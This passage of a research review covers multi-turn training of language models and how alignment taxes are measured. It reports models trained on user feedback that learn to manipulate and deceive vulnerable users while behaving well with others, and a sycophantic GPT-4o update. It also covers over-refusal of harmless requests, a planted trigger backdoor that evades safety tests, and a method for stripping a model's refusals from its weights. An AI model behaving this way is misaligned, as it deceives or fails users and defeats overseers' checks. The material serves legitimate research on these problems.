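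Other results also suggest that length is not the main cause. In conversations limited to 15 turns, the models that Lu and colleagues tested stayed close to their usual state when discussing code but drifted when the conversation was emotional. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), models lost accuracy when they received the question first and the clinical details over later turns, mainly because they answered too early. When the question came last, they were nearly as accurate as when they received everything in a single message, even though the details still arrived over several turns.

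Conversation length more plausibly explains why assistants forget instructions. As a conversation grows, the instructions receive a smaller share of the model's attention, which could make them easier to miss. Length might also contribute to weakened safeguards in conversations of hundreds of thousands of words, which are far longer than those in any of these experiments.

The remaining possibility is that training contains too few long conversations for a model to learn to stay consistent in them. This fits OpenAI's description of safety training as working best in short exchanges, and Gao and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own histories helped most in later turns. But none of these studies of pushback and drift varied the length of the training conversations. A fair test would have to vary length and subject separately, since a model might drift in a long conversation with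 a distressed user simply because its training included few distressed users.

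## Training on whole conversations instead of single replies

The most direct way to prepare a model for conversations is to train it on them and score how they turn out. The main difficulty is assigning credit. If an assistant writes ten replies and the user ends up with the wrong recipe, developers can't tell from the final score which reply was the mistake. They also need a trustworthy score and a realistic user to train with, and both are hard to get.

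### Scoring a reply by what follows it

In *COLLABLLM*, Wu and colleagues score each reply by simulating what might come next. Let h be the history, m the assistant's reply, f the rest of the conversation and g the user's goal. Their "multiturn-aware reward" is

MR(m | h, g) = E_f[R*(h, m, f | g)],

the average of a conversation-level reward R* over possible continuations. This estimates Q, the quantity that favoured asking in the recipe example. For each candidate reply, they ran three continuations with a language model playing the user, and averaged the results.

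The conversation-level reward has three parts:

R* = S − min(λn, 1) + J.

S measures success at the task, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is right. J is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was, and n is the number of tokens in the conversation. For code and maths, λ is 0.0005, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens loses 0.5 and one of 2,000 or more loses 1. With these weights, a short, highly interactive conversation that fails the task (0 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7) would score higher than a long, less interactive one that succeeds (1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3).

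Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so the simulation covers only a fixed number of future turns, usually two. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply provides code immediately, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks about the details first. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the score included the next two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher.

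Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with these scores and tested it with simulated users. The table compares the original model, the original model instructed to ask questions, and the version trained with online DPO, which collects new preference pairs as the model changes.

| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
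| Code (pass rate) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5% over the better of the two baselines. The absolute gains are two to four points, which in maths is eight of the 200 problems. Conversations also became shorter. Interactivity ratings rose by 46.3%, but this is less impressive because the training reward included a rating of interactivity.

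These results don't isolate the effect of looking ahead, so the researchers trained more models on the document task with immediate rewards, including one that used the full formula with a look-ahead of zero turns. The models trained with look-ahead wrote better documents in shorter conversations, and a longer look-ahead generally helped. This is good evidence that the look-ahead itself matters, though it comes from only one task.

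They then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the trained one rose. Some people complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

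This study is encouraging because it involved real users, but it tested the training process as a whole and didn't compare the result with a model trained on immediate rewards. GPT-4o also wrote the assistant's replies in the conversations used for the first stage of training, so part of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model.

### Dividing one score among many replies

Gao and colleagues, who tested the effect of training on a policy's own histories, also proposed a method called REFUEL. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two replies there, and finishes the conversation from each. Everything before that turn is the same, so on average any difference between the final scores comes from the two replies. Training then adjusts the policy π to minimise

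[(1/η) · (log(π(y | s) / π_t(y | s)) − log(π(y′ | s) / π_t(y′ | s))) − (R − R′)]².

Here y and y′ are the two replies, R and R′ are the scores of the finished conversations, π_t is the policy before the update, and η controls the size of the change. If R is 0.4 higher than R′ and η is 1, the target odds of y relative to y′ are e^0.4, or about 1.5, times the odds before the update.

The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. In the recipe example, asking first scores an average of 0.90 and answering immediately 0.78. But an immediate answer is right 60% of the time and then scores 1, while a conversation that starts with a question scores at most 0.95. So in most pairs the worse choice gets the higher score, and the policy needs many pairs to learn that asking is better.

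An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with REFUEL outperformed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in long dialogues judged by GPT-4. The smaller model was trained with the same simulated user used in the test, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* works from comparisons between whole conversations and doesn't convert them into scores. Its aim is a policy that no other policy beats,

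max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a conversation by π to one by π′. Such a policy can exist even when preferences run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. To credit a single reply, the algorithm estimates the chance that the finished conversation will beat one that the opposing policy holds from the beginning. The opponent is the current policy itself.

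In an experiment where models played a teacher and a student, training on comparisons of whole conversations did better than multi-turn training with a reward model. In a simulated car dealership, it learned about as well from comparisons as another algorithm did from the actual sale prices.

However, a comparison records which conversation was better but not by how much. Suppose a rater of the recipe conversations picks the higher-value one and tosses a coin when they tie. The rater will choose the conversation that began with an immediate answer 71% of the time, because answering immediately often saves a turn, even though the occasional wrong recipe makes it worse on average. This problem would be smaller if raters were nearly indifferent to small savings.

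Jiang and colleagues, at Meta, fit a model to logs of finished conversations to predict how each reply will turn out, so they don't have to simulate continuations during training. They label each logged reply with the conversation's final reward, reduced by 10% for every turn that follows. If a negotiation ends in a deal worth 0.8, the last reply gets 0.8 and the one before it gets 0.72. A bad reply in a successful negotiation still gets a high label, so the method depends on the logs containing similar replies from many other negotiations.

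The resulting policies asked about the other side's priorities and proposed complete deals sooner. In some tasks they also learned to concede on lower-priority issues in return for gains on others, though the reward did not describe these strategies.

Optimising for the whole conversation doesn't guarantee a better result. In the same six negotiation tasks, a multi-turn version of PPO left the model's scores about the same, and it did worse in every task than training on each turn as an independent problem. In haggling over a price, the starting model scored 0.36, multi-turn PPO 0.38 and independent turns 0.54. Each method had only four rounds of 400 conversations, which may have been too few for PPO, but data will often be scarce in practice too.

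All these methods also have trouble teaching a model a behavior it never produces. If the policy always answers immediately, both of REFUEL's sampled replies will be answers, and comparing them can't show the value of asking a question. REFUEL's theoretical guarantee therefore covers only strategies that already appear in the policy's own conversations. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the model's style while collecting data and note that a model that almost never reaches a deal may need other training first.

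### Judging a whole conversation

Many conversations don't end in a sale price or a checkable answer, so a person or a reward model has to score them. Averaging an ordinary reward model's scores over a conversation did not prevent the decline in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment.

*MUSIC* creates pairs of conversations that differ over several turns, which ordinary preference data lacks. Gemini 1.5 Pro continues an existing conversation in two versions, playing both user and assistant. The assistant answers normally in the better version, but in the worse one it invents a slightly different request at every turn and answers that instead. *MUSIC* adds about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary preference pairs and uses them to train a reward model from Gemma-2-9B.

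To test it, they had an assistant write up to eight candidate replies at each of three turns and let the reward model choose. A judge preferred the resulting conversations to those produced using a reward model trained without the extra data, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, which mainly tests comparisons of single replies, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, so learning to judge conversations didn't make the model worse at judging single replies.

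The judge was also Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the test may partly measure agreement with the model that created the data. The added faults are rather easy to see because each bad reply answers the wrong question, which a rater could notice without reading the rest of the conversation. It is unclear whether such training would help a reward model notice that an assistant has started six replies with "Okay", or that two good paragraphs don't fit together. The researchers used the reward model to select replies, not to train an assistant.

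### Learning from the same task in one message

Models do better when they receive a task all at once, so *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses a model's single-message answers to improve its answers in conversation. It does this through distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. The teacher and student start as the same model, but the teacher sees the task in one message and the student sees the conversation.

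They first fine-tune the model to ask or wait while information is missing. In the second stage, the student talks to the user until it has all the information, and training then reduces the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's over the final answer. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ a) + ½ KL(q ‖ a), where a = (p + q) / 2.

For each token, p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The divergence is 0 if they agree and at most about 0.69. In the snowball problem, suppose the teacher gives "5" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1 where the number of hours belongs. The student, still influenced by its early guess of three hours, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 0.28, and reducing it moves the student towards "5". The method makes a correction like this at every token of the answer, so there is no single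 score to divide among the replies.

Fine-tuning alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on maths conversations from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0% when the assistant's earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7% when the model wrote them itself. Training on the model's own earlier replies helped much more here than Gao and colleagues found with preference training.

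Chen and colleagues' self-distillation method, published with Intent-Eval, extends this to users who consider changing a requirement. The teacher receives the revised task if the user accepts the change, and the original task otherwise. The table gives average accuracy for four models on code, database, tool and maths tasks, with ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

| What the user does | Before training | Fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
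|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the task over several turns | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Also asks two neutral questions | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Accepts a change | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Rejects a change | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |
| Average | 40.3 | 47.4 | 51.1 |

The average gain over the original models is 10.81 points, but tool use improved by 21.5 points and code by only about 2. Self-distillation did no better than fine-tuning when the user rejected a change. For Qwen3-8B on maths, accuracy after a rejected change fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

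These results are strong evidence that training can recover much of the performance that models lose in conversation. But the method requires showing the teacher a complete version of the task, which someone still working out what they want can't provide. The student also can't learn from the teacher how to solve tasks that the teacher fails even when given the whole task in one message.

### Simulated users and real ones

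Most of these experiments train with language models that play users, and those users may be too easy to talk to. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B on whole conversations with the same judges and algorithm (GRPO), varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to OpenAI's models.

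They then asked 283 people to complete a writing task. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants, chose the better reply, and continued the conversation from it. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the original model, which is not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the other trained assistant.

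In conversations with its own simulator, however, the first assistant had improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A developer who tested it only with that simulator would have concluded that the training had worked very well. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write well-organised messages, whereas real users phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. The role-playing models in this experiment also almost never ended a conversation. Using a larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve the trained assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

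This seems to conflict with *COLLABLLM*, which also used a role-playing model and found benefits for real people, but the studies differed in both their training and their human tests. The training differences included the use of GPT-4o's replies and a reward for task success. In the human tests, Wu and colleagues had people rate the finished document and the whole interaction, whereas Suh and colleagues had them choose between replies at every turn. Choosing at every turn could undervalue a question that helps later in the conversation, for the same reason that ordinary preference ratings could.

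Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single replies, using histories from real conversations and the same judges and algorithm. They compared it with the other assistants on WildBench, where an assistant writes the last reply in each of 1,024 real conversations. The single-reply assistant won 57% to 63% of comparisons with the assistants trained with three kinds of role-playing user, and was about level with the one trained with the fine-tuned user, winning 49.3%.

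WildBench favours single-turn training because it doesn't measure how well an assistant steers a conversation. In full conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100 than the single-turn one. People didn't compare these two assistants directly. On this evidence, training on whole conversations has a small advantage over good single-turn training, but training with an unrealistic user can make the assistant worse than the single-turn one.

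The small advantage also took a lot of computation. Each training run took about three days on eight GPUs, for an assistant with only 3 billion parameters. Two of the GPUs trained the assistant, and the other six ran the simulated user and the judges. Jiang and colleagues' method could avoid much of this computation by learning from logs of real conversations, but in their experiments a language model played the other side of each negotiation.

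### What happens to single replies

If training on conversations made a model worse at answering complete requests, developers would have to choose between doing well on those requests and doing well in conversations. Few of the papers on these methods include a test of this in their main results, but *Found in Conversation* does, for school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

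| Model | One message: before | One message: after | Several turns: before | Several turns: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.5 | 58.3 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.5 | 73.8 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 83.6 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.9 | 79.5 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 88.3 | 89.8 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

Accuracy on problems given complete in a single message fell by an average of 1.1 points, while accuracy in conversation rose by about 22. When the single message listed the pieces of the problem, the average loss was 3.0 points, and the smallest model lost 7.6. Chen, Wu and Leskovec suggest that the smallest model had too little spare capacity to learn the new behaviour without losing some of the old. For the larger models, the changes were within the margin of error. The loss seems small compared with the gain, but the single-message test used the same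 kind of problem as the training, so it wouldn't detect damage to other abilities.

The results for *ICPO* and those of Suh and colleagues also suggest that a large trade-off is avoidable. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 61.5% of the judges' criteria, compared with 51.1% for the original model and 61.0% for the one trained on single replies. Its numerical accuracy and the correctness of its code didn't change significantly.

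A clearer drawback is that a model may start asking unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues tested their coding assistant, without further training, on questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this change is worthwhile only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. A needless question is often less harmful than a wrong guess, which would lower that threshold.

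### When the user's approval is the reward

When developers train on how conversations turn out, an obvious reward is what users do or feel at the end. Jiang and colleagues, for example, suggest testing each new policy on real users, tracking outcomes such as purchases, and training the next policy on the logs. A policy can score higher by serving people better, but also by misleading them, as Liang and colleagues' simulated shopping assistant did.

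In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded to such behavior with positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

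The experiment traced the manipulation to training on simulated users' approval, but it doesn't establish how often real users would reward manipulation. Scoring the whole conversation might even strengthen the incentive to manipulate, because a policy could learn to use its early replies to influence a later rating. Farquhar and colleagues gave a similar reason for keeping outcomes out of the reward.

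Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none of them, and the average rating will look good either way. Williams and Carroll caution against relying on further safety training or on a judge model that filters out bad replies during training, although these seem the most promising remedies.

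## What an alignment tax is and how it is measured

Improving a model in one respect can make it worse in another. In *Found in Conversation*, for example, training models on whole conversations lowered their accuracy on problems given in a single message by about a point. Researchers call a loss like this an alignment tax when it comes from making a model aligned. The term also covers other downsides of alignment, such as the extra money and time it takes, but researchers mostly measure lost ability, and they rarely measure it in conversations.

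### Where the term comes from

The idea started as a claim about time. *Aligning adds time*, a 2017 Alignment Forum page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, compares two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned AI, and the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky argues that the careful project would normally take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. For example, if the careless project takes two years, the careful one would normally need at least three.

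The argument relies heavily on comparisons with other engineering, such as NASA software that cost 100 times as much per line because it had to be almost free of bugs. These comparisons make some delay plausible, but they can't establish how long the delay would be for AI.

The name comes from a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, later published as *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020). According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

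LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, explains the term by its two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. For anything in between, Christiano distinguishes between companies and governments being willing to accept the tax and researchers finding ways to reduce it.

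Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, were among the first to measure an alignment tax in language models. They called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. Their simplest method involved no training. They placed about 4,600 words of example conversations with a well-behaved assistant before each request.

Askell and colleagues tested the prompt on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It typically lowered small models' scores on language and coding tests, presumably by confusing them, but large models did about as well with it as without it. The prompt also took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens that the models could process at once. To free that space, they trained a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original gave with it.

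### Three kinds of tax, and a negative one

Yudkowsky's tax was a delay and Askell and colleagues' was a loss of ability. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he was working on alignment at OpenAI, gives these costs separate names and adds one more:

- *Performance tax*: the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version.
- *Development tax*: the cost of the work, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate replies.
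- *Time-to-deployment tax*: the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to release.

Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the model's size. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, but by the time of the essay it could do the same process in three because it could reuse data and code. Leike expected this progress to stop helping once models did work that people struggle to evaluate, since developers would then need new methods.

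How much each tax matters depends on what the model is for. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a less aligned rival. An AI system that does alignment research could bear a much higher one. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. Delay would be more serious in this case, because alignment research has to keep up with the models.

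A performance tax measured in test points is hard to compare with other costs, so Leike proposes converting it into compute. If an aligned model needs T% more compute per request to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%.

For example, suppose a model solved 75% of a set of coding problems before alignment training and solves 50% afterwards. If it makes two independent attempts at each problem and a reliable check picks out any correct one, it solves 1 − 0.5² = 75% again. It now does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. If a model needs four attempts instead of one, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (The essay gives 40% for this case, which counts all four attempts rather than the three extra ones.)

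This conversion has limits. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again. If the loss comes from refusals, the model may refuse again on the second attempt. Many requests also have no reliable check for picking the better reply.

The tax can also be negative, which means that alignment training improved the model. For example, people preferred the version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. Leike points out that standard tests don't capture this difference in usability well. The comparison leaves out any usefulness lost by refusing legitimate requests.

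### Separating safety from helpfulness

The InstructGPT example raises a problem with the term "alignment tax", because "aligned" covers both helpful and harmless. A single figure for the tax can therefore combine two kinds of training with quite different effects. Preference optimisation for helpfulness teaches a model to write replies that people like, while safety training teaches it to avoid harmful ones, sometimes by refusing.

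Many papers don't separate the effects of safety training from those of training to follow instructions. For example, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the InstructGPT paper as evidence that improving safety can reduce general ability, although OpenAI trained InstructGPT mainly to follow instructions.

Suppose a pretrained model scores 50 on a set of tests. Training for helpfulness raises the score to 62, and safety training then lowers it to 58. Comparing only the first and last scores gives a negative tax of 8 points, which hides the 4 points lost during safety training. To measure that loss, a researcher needs the checkpoint between the two stages. If the developer trained for both at once, there is no such checkpoint, and the researcher needs a separate run without the safety data.

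The distinction is especially important for conversations because the argument that raters undervalue clarifying questions is about preference optimisation, and it would apply even to a model with no safety training. Measuring how much safety training degrades a model's performance therefore doesn't test that argument. Safety training could harm conversations in other ways, for example by making an assistant refuse halfway through a legitimate task.

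### Subtracting one score from another

The usual way to measure a performance tax is to run the same tests before and after training. Sun and colleagues write this as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D),

where Φ is the score on a fixed suite of tests D, θ_pre is the pretrained model and θ_safe is the model after safety training. If the score falls from 80 to 77, the tax is 3 points. The calculation is simple, but there are several reasons why the answer can be misleading.

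The measured tax depends on the choice of baseline. Pretrained models follow instructions poorly, so their scores can understate what they know. Training may then raise the score by making the model easier to use, and this gain can hide a loss of knowledge. Sun and colleagues' experiments instead start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. That is a sensible choice, but it means the experiments measure only the tax from additional safety training, not the total tax that the formula describes.

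Developers often combine safety training with other training, which can hide a loss. If a developer adds mathematics practice that raises the suite's score by 6 points to a stage in which safety training lowers it by 4, the suite shows a gain of 2. Poorly chosen training settings can also damage a model whatever the data is about, so a real loss isn't necessarily caused by safety training. Sun and colleagues think that safety training often interferes with what a model has already learned, but they also list data selection, badly specified objectives and optimizer settings as possible causes of a drop.

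Refusals cause a different kind of error. Suppose a model could answer 90 of 100 biology questions, but after safety training it refuses 6 of those 90. If an automatic marker counts refusals as wrong answers, the score falls from 90 to 84, as if the model had lost some knowledge of biology. The user is worse off either way, but better training on when to refuse could recover refused answers and not lost knowledge. Reporting right, wrong and refused answers separately avoids the confusion. Reporting only the accuracy on answered questions wouldn't, because a model can raise it by refusing the hard ones.

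A test may also be too easy to show a loss, because a model with ability to spare on every question can lose some of it and still get the same score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, cites an analysis of 60 widely used tests. The analysis found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well.

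Small differences are also hard to separate from chance. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the errors are independent, so a tax of 3 points could easily be noise. Comparing the two models question by question makes the estimate more precise. Many researchers don't report any uncertainty, however. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

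Finally, the formula leaves out how much safety the training achieved. Suppose one method lowers the score by 2 points and leaves a model that complies with 40% of harmful requests, while another lowers it by 4 points and reduces compliance to 5%. The first method has the lower tax in the formula, but it might lower the score by far more than 4 points if it also reduced compliance to 5%.

### Training two copies of the same model

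Matched models solve the problems of baseline and mixed training. A researcher trains two copies of one model identically, except that ordinary examples replace the safety examples in one copy's data.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained both on the same 60,000 requests and replies in six languages, mixing in another 20,000 ordinary examples for one copy and 20,000 safety examples for the other.

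The researchers tested both copies on requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). A judge model, GPT-5-mini, compared the two replies to each request for helpfulness. The measure is

Cost_L = P(reply without safety training preferred, in language L),

so 50% means that safety training made no difference overall, and a higher figure means that it made replies less helpful. The cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The safety examples therefore seem to have made replies somewhat less helpful in English and more helpful in the other languages, which is a negative tax.

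The match isn't quite perfect, because the safety examples were all in English, whereas the ordinary examples they replaced were in all six languages. The copies therefore also differed in how much practice they had in each language. This difference should have made the safety-trained copy worse outside English, but the opposite happened, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

### Lost usefulness on harmless requests

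Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so outside researchers can't retrain a company's model with that data left out. In their main experiment, Yoon and colleagues instead compared each of four released models with a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed.

For the removal, researchers record a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and find the direction in which the two differ. They then adjust the model's weights so that it can no longer produce activity in that direction. This requires no new training data, which could itself have changed how helpful the model was.

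The table gives the average alignment tax over three sets of harmless but sensitive requests, with 100 requests from each set in each language. The other languages are Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

| Model | Cost in English (%) | Average cost in other languages (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 |
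| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages consistently pay more for safety. That is too strong, since it clearly holds for only two of the four models. (The Qwen3 figure is also doubtful, because the paper's detailed results for that model imply a difference of only about −1.)

"Pay more" is a slightly odd description even for Gemma and Qwen2.5, because their costs are below 50% in every language on average, which means the judge usually preferred the original, safety-trained model. On these figures, the benefit of safety training is smaller outside English. Removing refusals may also have damaged the models a little. The altered Gemma scored 2.5 to 4.8 points lower than the original on ordinary multilingual tests, so a cost below 50% isn't good evidence that safety training itself made replies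 better.

The damage was fairly similar across languages, so the differences between them are more informative. To check whether these differences come from safety, Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary requests unrelated to danger. The difference between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma and from 10.9 to −0.1 for Qwen2.5. An ordinary test suite would therefore have missed most or all of this effect.

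Counting refusals would also have missed much of the loss in helpfulness. Refusals explained most of the loss on the requests closest to being harmful. On the other two sets, the original and altered models refused almost equally often in most cases, but the judge still found differences in helpfulness, mainly in how practical and complete the replies were. These differences may partly reflect a preference for longer replies. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, the differences shrank by about 30%, to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

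After the removal, the models also differed in safety. Gemma gave unsafe answers to 84% of harmful requests in English, but Llama to only 30%. Llama's alignment tax of about 50% may be partly due to comparing two versions that were both fairly safe. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's tax is low outside English because its safety training doesn't work there. But the original Qwen3 gave unsafe answers about as often in the other languages (7.0%) as in English (6.7%), which counts against that explanation.

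### The cost of reaching a fixed level of safety

Researchers can make alignment taxes comparable by first choosing a level of safety and then measuring what it takes to reach it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes a framework for doing this across models of different sizes. For each risk, a researcher sets a maximum rate of harmful behaviour, along with limits on how often the model may refuse harmless requests and how much ability it may lose. Without the last two limits, a model could meet the safety target by refusing everything.

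Canale suggests measuring how many failures a fixed search finds, how much data or computing it takes to reach a target level of safety, and how much ability the model has lost once it gets there. The last is the performance tax at a fixed level of safety.

In this framework, the loss can be expressed as an equivalent loss of training compute. Suppose that, within a family of models, each doubling of training compute adds 5 points to the score. If a model falls from 70 to 65 in reaching the safety target, it performs like a model trained with half the compute. A fall of 2 points is equivalent to losing about 24% of the compute, since 2^(−2/5) is about 0.76.

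This also helps with tests that are close to their ceiling. If doubling the compute adds only 1 point on such a test, the same fall of 2 points is equivalent to losing three quarters of the compute. When alignment improves the model, the tax is negative, so Canale recommends treating it as a quantity that can be positive or negative.

To describe how a burden changes with size, the framework uses

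B_r(N) = a_r · N^(α_r),

where B_r is the burden for risk r, N is the size of the model and a_r is a constant. The exponent α_r determines whether larger models become relatively harder to make safe. At 1, the burden grows in proportion to size. At 0.6, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much safety training, so the burden falls to 40% of its former share of a budget that grows with size.

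Canale's first measurements cover five risks, and the table gives results for four of them, omitting a hidden behaviour. The exponents are for the compute needed to reach the target, and their intervals are adjusted for multiple comparisons.

| What the training corrected | Models | Exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers' vulnerability to attacks | Pythia, up to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
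| False answers to factual questions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Answers that favour, for example, seeking power | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

For the first three, the alignment tax became relatively smaller as models grew. The result for sycophancy is inconclusive because its interval includes values above and below 1. Two extra training runs with the largest model changed the estimate to 0.83, but the result remained inconclusive.

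None of these exponents measures lost ability. Canale allowed accuracy to fall by at most 2 points and measured how much training the correction took within that limit. In Leike's terms, that training is part of the development tax, and the 2-point limit is a cap on the performance tax. The framework's own method for measuring lost ability is still a proposal.

The result for false answers also depends on the target. Larger models started closer to the fixed target of 10% false answers, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own rate of false answers, the exponent rose to 0.57, and its interval reached 1.

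A fixed safety level is also only as reliable as the test that defines it. To study hidden behaviour, Canale trained models to give a hostile reply whenever a secret trigger appeared in the request. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour at every model size. When it didn't, the behaviour remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Those models would have passed a safety test that didn't include the trigger.

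### A cost that single-turn tests cannot detect

Yoon and colleagues' comparisons and Canale's tests of Qwen2.5 all score the answer to a single request. Even Canale's test of sycophancy puts the user's opinion and the question in one message, so it can't show whether a model gives in after several objections. If training makes a model worse specifically at conversations, tests like these can't detect it.

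Suppose researchers test a model before and after alignment training, each time giving it the same tasks both in one message and spread over several turns.

| | Full task in one message | Spread over several turns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| After training | 88 | 61 | 27 |
| Change | +8 | +1 | +7 |

A single-turn suite measures only the first column, so it shows a gain of 8, or a tax of −8. The result would be the same even if the multi-turn score had fallen to 50. OpenAI had a similar problem with its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which generally looked good in offline tests even though the model had become sycophantic.

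Here the gap widened from 20 points to 27, but neither score fell. Whether this counts as a tax depends on the definition. Leike's definition compares the model's performance on one capability before and after training. If that capability is handling a task over several turns, there is no tax, because the score rose from 60 to 61. Someone who uses the assistant this way is no worse off, but has barely benefited from the training.

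The tax can also be defined by the share of its single-message score that a model keeps in conversation. Before training, the model kept 75% of that score when the task came in pieces, and afterwards it kept 69%. If it had still kept 75%, it would have scored 66 over several turns, so the tax is 5 points. This definition assumes that the two scores would normally rise in proportion, which they may not. Scores in conversation might be limited by something the training didn't affect, such as how well the model finds information in a long history.

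Researchers could get a firmer answer by training a matched model, a second copy trained in the same way but without the alignment data. Suppose this copy scores 88 on full tasks and 66 over several turns. The alignment data then lowered the multi-turn score by 5 points, even though the aligned model does slightly better than the original. If the copy instead scores 88 and 61, the alignment data had no effect on either score, and the wider gap came from the rest of the training.

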